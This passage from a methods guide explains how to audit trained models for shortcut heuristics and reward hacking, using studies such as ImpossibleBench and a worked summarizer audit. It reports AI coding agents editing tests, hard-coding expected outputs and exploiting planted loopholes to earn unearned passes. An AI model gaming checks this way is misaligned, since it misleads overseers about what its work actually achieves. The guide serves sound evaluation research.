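The function passes the first held-out test because the right answer is also its default. Held-out tests should therefore have varied answers. The last check doesn't require a trusted solution, since replacing vowels with other vowels can't change the vowel count. But it has to start from a visible test input, because the function returns 0 for both "banana" and "bonono" and would pass a comparison of those two.

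*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) holds out 30% to 60% of the tests. These include reworded inputs, boundary values such as an order exactly at the refund limit, and pairs of inputs that differ in a known way and must produce outputs that differ in a known way.

Failing a held-out test doesn't prove that a program is hard-coded. A function that mistakenly counts only lowercase vowels would also fail on "Apple". *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore has a model read each program and flag it if it copies specific values from the visible tests or returns fixed values designed to pass them. It calculates the hard-coding rate only among programs that pass the visible tests. If a model passes on 100 of 1,000 problems and hard-codes 50 of those, its rate is 50%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 5%, and a model that never passed anything would score 0%, the same as one that solved every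 problem without hard-coding.

Passing the held-out tests doesn't prove that a solution is general either. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, used a heuristic that passed both the visible and the held-out tests of a problem because neither set was varied enough. In three other cases, the model hard-coded a few test answers and still failed the visible tests. Comparing visible and held-out scores would have missed all six, so reading a sample of the programs is worthwhile.

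A gap between visible and hidden scores also needs a control, because the hidden tests may just be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, uses fixed reference designs as the control. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' scores fell by 0.107 more from the visible to the hidden tests than those of the best-known designs (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was related to building size, which mattered more in the hidden set. On another task, speeding up the small Python interpreter MicroPython, one model mostly built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the interpreter.

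Renaming can test a policy that reads code as well as one that writes it. Lu and colleagues had models find the Python function that matched a written description, then replaced the function and variable names with neutral ones. CodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right function always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, fell from 0.869 to 0.507. The model had relied heavily on matching names to the description. This is partly reasonable because good names indicate what code is for, but a search tool that depends on them will struggle with badly named code.

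### ImpossibleBench

A hard-coded program and a correct one can both pass ordinary visible tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates them by making the tests contradict the task description. In the vowel example, its "one-off" version might require an answer of 3 for "apple", while its "conflicting" version would keep the correct test and add the wrong one. A function that counts vowels correctly fails both versions, so a pass means the model followed the tests rather than the description.

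ImpossibleBench altered the tests for 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and about 350 real software issues from SWE-bench. For SWE-bench, it discarded any altered test that either the original repair or an empty repair could pass. Models could see and edit the tests and received feedback on failed submissions. Their instructions were to stop and point out faulty tests, and not to write code just to pass them.

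GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. These rates include cases where the model edited the tests, which is not a heuristic in the sense used here. Claude models mostly edited the tests. On one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that recognized the tested situation and returned the result the test required. On a conflicting task, GPT-4.1 similarly wrote code that checked for the name `other_method`, which the test used, and returned the expected text.

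A high rate doesn't mean that a model has collapsed. GPT-5 was also the strongest of the tested models on the original tasks, so it could often solve problems properly. The benchmark measures which instruction a model follows when two conflict, and the wording of the prompt strongly affects the result. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a looser prompt and 1% under the strict one. The loosest prompt told models to follow the description and also to pass all the tests, so a model that passes under that prompt is partly following instructions.

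Hiding the tests reduced passes to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only kept models from editing them but not from hard-coding answers. Letting models stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's pass rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark, found that some altered test files didn't work. It therefore excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks, but only one LiveCodeBench task in each version. A model can't pass a test file that won't run, even by hard-coding answers, so the original SWE-bench rates may be too low.

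### Rates for newer models

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives more recent figures for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software issues. It reports how many apparent passes were unearned, a category that includes more than hard-coding.

| Model | Unearned passes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% |
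| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% |

For both companies, the rate rose sharply with one model and fell sharply with a later one, so newer or stronger models don't reliably have higher or lower rates. The Anthropic and OpenAI models worked on different numbers of tasks, which makes comparisons between the companies less certain. The true rate could be as high as about 4% even where the observed rate was zero.

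The rate of unearned passes depends on the benchmark as well as the model. On MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, the same study found none among Fable 5's 295 passes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports similar variation across 21 text games with planted loopholes, where a model's behavior in one setting did not predict its behavior in another. An investigator therefore has to measure the rate on the policy's own task rather than rely on a published figure for the model it started from.

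### Agents that do nothing

For an agent that acts through tools, doing nothing is the equivalent of returning the input unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that gave only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. This agent succeeded on 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

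Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible. A customer may ask to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the right outcome is to leave the booking as it is. The empty agent gets that outcome without knowing the rules. Refusing correctly is a skill, so it is better to report these tasks separately than to delete them. The tasks that require a change are the disagreement set, and the GPT-4o agent's score on those would show what it could do that the empty agent couldn't.

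A model can also match a trivial agent because the benchmark is faulty. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined ComtradeBench, where an agent has to download pages of trade records, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8.

The models had little chance to do better than the script, because the program around them handled the retries, the duplicates and the submission. The scorer also checked only the submission's format and the agent's own report, and didn't compare the records with the true ones. An empty data file with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

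Zhang and colleagues then left those decisions to the models and scored the records directly. F1 scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. Changing only the scorer would not have separated the models, since all seven in that comparison still tied when the surrounding program made the decisions. The earlier tie with the script was therefore not evidence that Claude had collapsed.

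A do-nothing run can also catch plain scoring errors. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a book chapter it was supposed to summarize and then stopped. The benchmark gave the empty submission a perfect score, even though its own validity check had marked it invalid.

Some recent benchmarks include such runs from the start. *BIABench* (2026), which tests microscope image analysis, scores an empty folder and a report that describes a full analysis but includes no results. Both get zero for their results on every task. It also scores the correct answers to confirm that a perfect score is possible. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) replaces missing predictions with uninformative default answers, then reports each agent's headroom share with those defaults as the baseline.

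An agent can score above zero without doing anything useful. *CogArena* (2026) puts agents through psychology experiments, with a script that presses random keys as the baseline. After an early run showed that random pressing passed some of the checks too easily, the researchers tightened or replaced those checks. The script still averages 31.31, so an agent that scores 35 has done little better than pressing keys at random. The script scores this high partly because it gets credit for always reaching the end of the experiment.

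## Reaching a verdict: a worked audit and common false alarms

In this invented audit, a team has fine-tuned two news summarizers, Alder and Birch, and wants to know whether either has collapsed into lead-3. Both write three-sentence summaries in their own words, and the team trained both against a reward model fitted to raters' comparisons. The test set has 1,000 articles.

Before looking at any outputs, the team writes down its definitions. A summary agrees with lead-3 if at least two of its three sentences trace back to the article's first three. The oracle is the three-sentence extract with the best ROUGE score. An article is late-content if all three oracle sentences come from its second half, and 300 articles qualify. This criterion is stricter than Grenander and colleagues' ranking by average position. A score counts as about the same as lead-3's if it is within 0.016, a tenth of the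 gap between lead-3 and the oracle.

| | Lead-3 | Alder | Birch | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, all 1,000 articles | 0.400 | 0.412 | 0.415 | 0.560 |
| Headroom share | 0% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 100% |
| Agreement with lead-3, all articles | 100% | 88% | 62% | 56% |
| Agreement with lead-3, 300 late-content articles | 100% | 81% | 18% | 0% |
| Score, 300 late-content articles | 0.260 | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.490 |
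| Score, other 700 articles | 0.460 | 0.472 | 0.445 | 0.590 |

The 90% interval for Alder's advantage over lead-3 runs from 0.009 to 0.015, inside the margin, so Alder passes an equivalence test. Birch's interval runs from 0.007 to 0.023, so its result is inconclusive. The two summarizers look almost the same from their overall scores alone.

The late-content articles distinguish Alder from Birch. Alder stays with the opening on 81% of them, while the oracle never does. Alder closes only 5% of the headroom on these articles, while Birch closes 37%. Birch's overall score is low because it does worse than lead-3 on the other 700 articles, much as the careless repairer in the earlier code example fixed some functions and broke others.

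### The perturbation test and the control runs

For the perturbation test, the team takes 200 articles whose best extract is the first three sentences and moves those sentences to the end. A summarizer that judges content should still use them, while the Lead-3 heuristic would take the three sentences that now come first.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the moved sentences | 13% | 74% |
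| Uses the new opening | 80% | 11% |
| Neither | 7% | 15% |

As a control of the same size, the team instead moves three sentences from the middle of each article to the end. The content of the summary stays the same for 97% of Alder's articles and 94% of Birch's, so moving text by itself rarely changes what either model's summary says. Birch's 74% also shows that the edited articles could still be summarized.

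The summarizers started from different models, so each needs its own control run. The team repeats each training run with a reward that depends only on how closely the summary matches the article's first three sentences.

| | All articles | Late-content articles |
|---|---|---|
| Alder before training | 0.371 | 0.284 |
| Alder | 0.412 | 0.272 |
| Alder's control | 0.402 | 0.268 |
| Birch before training | 0.374 | 0.291 |
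| Birch | 0.415 | 0.345 |
| Birch's control | 0.401 | 0.266 |

On all articles, the controls reproduce about three quarters of Alder's gain and two thirds of Birch's. Any policy that learns lead-3 will score about 0.400 on this test set, so this result alone is not a good reason to suspect Birch. The late-content column is more informative. Training lowered Alder's score there almost as much as a reward for matching the opening did, but raised Birch's by 0.054.

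Alder has mostly collapsed into lead-3, but it uses text beyond the opening in 57 of the 300 late-content articles. Birch has not collapsed, but it may not be worth buying, because lead-3 is free to run and scores nearly as well on this mix of articles.

### A decision table

The table below generalizes this reasoning. Agreement on the disagreement set counts as high if it is more than two thirds of the way from the oracle's agreement to 100%, and as low if it is less than one third of the way. These cutoffs are arbitrary, so the investigator should set them in advance and publish the numbers as well as the verdict.

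| Score compared with the rule | Agreement on the disagreement set | When the cue moves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | High | Output follows the rule | Collapsed |
| Clearly higher | High | Output follows the rule | Partly reliant |
| Any | In between | Output sometimes follows the rule | Partly reliant |
| Any | Low | Output follows the content | Not collapsed |
| Any | Too few items to measure | No usable test | The test set cannot tell |
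| Any | High | Output follows the content | The test set cannot tell until someone explains the conflict |

The table omits the control run because the verdict is about a policy's behavior, and the control run helps explain how that behavior arose.

A test set can fail to distinguish policies even if it is large. *Can Classical Semantic-Extractive Summarization Be Evaluated in Hindi?* (2026) reports that lead-3 scores 0.451 on ROUGE-2 on a Hindi news benchmark. The reference summaries are lightly edited copies of each article's opening. A system whose summary starts anywhere else loses points even if it selects well, so the benchmark can't distinguish good selection from a position rule. The study recommends human-written references that draw on the whole article, ideally several per article.

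### False alarms

**The rule may be right for the domain.** *Earlier Isn't Always Better* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2019) measured what share of the oracle's sentences simple selection rules found in nine text collections. On Newsroom, a large news collection, choosing the opening sentences found 37.8% and choosing at random found 9.0%. On XSum, also news, the figures were 8.7% and 8.4%. Relying on the opening is sensible for Newsroom but barely better than random selection for XSum. An investigator should therefore compare the rule with random selection on the kind of text the policy will receive.

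Even then, the rule's high score has two possible explanations. *Get To The Point* (2017), which introduced a summarizer that can copy words from its source, reports higher ROUGE scores when the model read only the first 400 tokens of each article instead of 800. It suggests that news style may make lead-3 strong under any metric. It also points out that people choose different details for their summaries, so a score based on one reference favors the safest choice. Asking careful readers to compare the summaries would help distinguish these explanations.

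Some cues are also part of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features, such as the punctuation in a film review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation. A good model should ignore the first kind but has to use words like "not". If deleting "not" from "the film was not good" changes the model's answer, the model is working properly. Answering "negative" to "not bad at all" would be a fault. Length can be similar, since users sometimes ask for longer answers, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes.

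**Agreement may come from shared correct answers.** If two systems have accuracies m and p and make their errors independently, they are both right or both wrong on a share of items equal to

mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two systems with 95% accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items. Kappa subtracts this expected agreement, but it relies on little data when errors are rare. Klein and colleagues point out that it is undefined if both systems are perfect and zero if only one is. If a policy makes only a few errors, the investigator needs harder test items rather than a better formula.

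**A policy may use the rule only on easy items.** Birch agrees with lead-3 on 81% of the 700 articles outside the late-content set, about as often as the oracle does (80%). It is reasonable to summarize news by starting with the opening and reading further when the opening is uninformative. The perturbation test checks whether a model reads further by making the opening of an easy article uninformative, and Birch usually passed.

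### Rules that an audit can miss

A low agreement rate rules out only the heuristics on the list. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains why no method can guarantee a complete list: two causal models can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable outside it. Any set of edits also covers only some of the shortcuts in real data.

A language model can at least add to the list. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses one to propose surface patterns from training examples with the labels hidden. Each pattern is written as a short program that returns true or false, and is kept only if it is associated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. In MNLI, for instance, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

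That is a fact about the data, so two further steps check whether the trained model uses the pattern. The first tests whether the model predicts the pattern's usual label unusually often on items where the pattern is present but that label is wrong. The second removes the pattern with a small edit that keeps the correct answer, and measures how far the label's predicted probability falls. Of ten patterns, nine passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same examples. No patterns passed on sentiment classification. An audit that stopped at the correlations would have flagged all these models equally. These checks have so far been completed only on classifiers, and a summarizer would need patterns that compare the summary with its source.

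Auditors can search reward models in a similar way. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 pairs of responses to identify six features that one reward model may favor, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and, less predictably, uncertainty expressed in numbers.

**Mixtures of rules.** *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) finds that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. A summarizer could also mix rules, copying the opening of 45% of articles, the longest paragraph of 30% and the closing quotation of 15%. The best single rule would match only 45% of its outputs, but the three together would match 90%. The investigator should therefore also count the outputs that match at least one rule. A longer list of rules matches more outputs by chance, so the investigator should do the same count on the human reference summaries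 for comparison.

A mixture of heuristics still leaves a disagreement set. Jung and colleagues combined three rules, which pick sentences by their position, their variety, and their similarity to the rest of the document. On Newsroom, the three rules together missed 54.4% of the oracle's sentences.

**Some rules appear only on hard inputs.** Helff and colleagues found most of their shortcuts in the harder half of their tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports the same tendency in games with planted loopholes. Across most models and games, the share of attempts that used a loophole rose when the games were made harder, by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle and by adding disks or shuffles in two other puzzles. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often found the loophole only after several games, then almost always used it again. An audit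 of easy, single games would have missed much of this behavior.

**Rules that appear late in training.** Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in a model judge so that they could see when a policy began to exploit it. The reward was

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the output has the planted feature and 0 otherwise. They dated the onset to the first step at which two smoothed measures both passed a threshold: the average bonus, and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

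In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. On an instruction-following dataset, a preference for certain words emerged at step 116, for a particular format at step 301, and for self-praise at step 478. An audit at step 400 would have found no problem in the self-praise run. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the planted feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps, which suggests that ordinary training was already strengthening it. The two runs without exploitation may have been too short.

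Repeated runs of the same training recipe can also have different onset times, so *SimHack* (2026) treats the onset as a probability distribution. It finds that the starting model's rate of exploitation does not determine the onset time. Clearing a training recipe, rather than one finished policy, therefore requires checking several seeds and checkpoints.

### Locating the cause

Once an audit finds a collapsed policy, the team needs to know whether the reward, the labelers, the data or the metric is responsible. It can find out by scoring the same rule under each. For Alder, the team takes 100 late-content articles from outside the test set, has an editor write a good summary of each, and compares these summaries with lead-3.

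| Who or what compares the summaries | Prefers the editor's summary |
|---|---|
| Careful readers with plenty of time | 88% |
| Raters working as they did for the training data | 81% |
| Alder's reward model | 78% |
| ROUGE | 84% |

If the raters had preferred lead-3 and the careful readers had not, the labelling would be the likely cause, as it may have been in OpenAI's 2019 study, where copying was also the easiest way to be accurate. If only the reward model had scored lead-3 higher, the reward model would be at fault. If only ROUGE had scored it higher, the policy might be better than its ROUGE score. Here all four rate the editor higher, so the team checks the training data and finds that only 4% of the articles are late-content, which means Alder rarely lost reward by following the rule.

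Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon or list formatting, and showed them to people, four reward models and three model judges. They also examined the human choices in the reward models' training data.

The cause seems to differ by feature. When only one of two training answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and the reward models conflicted with people over lists in only about 15% of the new pairs, so the preference for lists probably came from people. For jargon, annotators chose the answer that used it only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models conflicted with people in over half of the new pairs. The reward models seem to have greatly exaggerated a slight tendency in the data. Further training on pairs in which the answer with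 the exaggerated feature always lost reduced the average conflict rate from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the problem remained.

The do-nothing agent succeeded on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because the metric was flawed. Zhu and colleagues trace this to a scorer that mainly checks the final state of the database. Doing nothing succeeded on only 6% of the benchmark's retail tasks, so the same scorer can be much more misleading on some sets of tasks than on others.

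### What to rerun after a fix

The team adds late-content articles to Alder's training data and trains it again. Agreement with lead-3 on the late-content test articles falls from 81% to 22%, but the score on those articles rises only from 0.272 to 0.281. A histogram of source positions shows that 58% of the summary content now comes from the final fifth of the article. Alder has learned to copy endings instead, because the added articles were mostly court reports, which end with the verdict.

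Rerunning only the test that Alder had failed would have missed this. The medical policy described earlier also moved from one shortcut to another. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites earlier work that named this pattern the Whac-a-Mole effect. Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible results of a fix by whether quality improves and whether some other unwanted feature changes.

| True quality | Other features stay the same | Another feature changes |
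|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably separate success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response is known. This is because the policy will write different responses after the fix. In their proof, the same corrected reward model passes the same checks in four cases but leads to a different outcome in each, depending on the starting model.

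The team therefore has to repeat the whole audit on outputs written after the fix, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing so with at least two starting models. A clean result still covers only the features the team measured, so confidence deserves particular attention even if the fix concerned something else. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

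### What to report

Published evaluations often omit basic settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) flags any result that lacks the sampling temperature or the maximum output length, and for agents also requires the surrounding program, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. *EvalCards* (2025) asks for the prompts themselves. To repeat an audit for collapse, another team also needs:

- every rule as a program, including those that matched nothing, with the date it was frozen
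- the definition of agreement, the margin and the cutoffs
- the list of items in the disagreement set and how they were chosen
- raw scores and agreement rates for the policy, the rule, the oracle and the human references, on the full set and the disagreement set, with intervals
- the edited inputs, the control edits and what each hypothesis predicted
- the reward code, seeds and checkpoints of the main and control runs
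- all the outputs, so that others can test rules nobody had thought of.

A team with only a day and no training budget can still do a useful check. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) scored each system's summaries against both the human references and the article's first three sentences. Every system's summaries overlapped more with the opening than with the references. This check takes a few lines of code, but the team also needs to score the human references against the opening, because good news summaries overlap with it too.

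The team can then pick 50 late-content articles by hand, measure agreement on those, move the opening sentences in 20 other articles, and read all 70 summaries. With 50 articles, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish Alder's 81% from Birch's 18%. The sample is far too small to show that a policy and a rule score the same. Without a control run, the team also can't say whether training caused the behavior.
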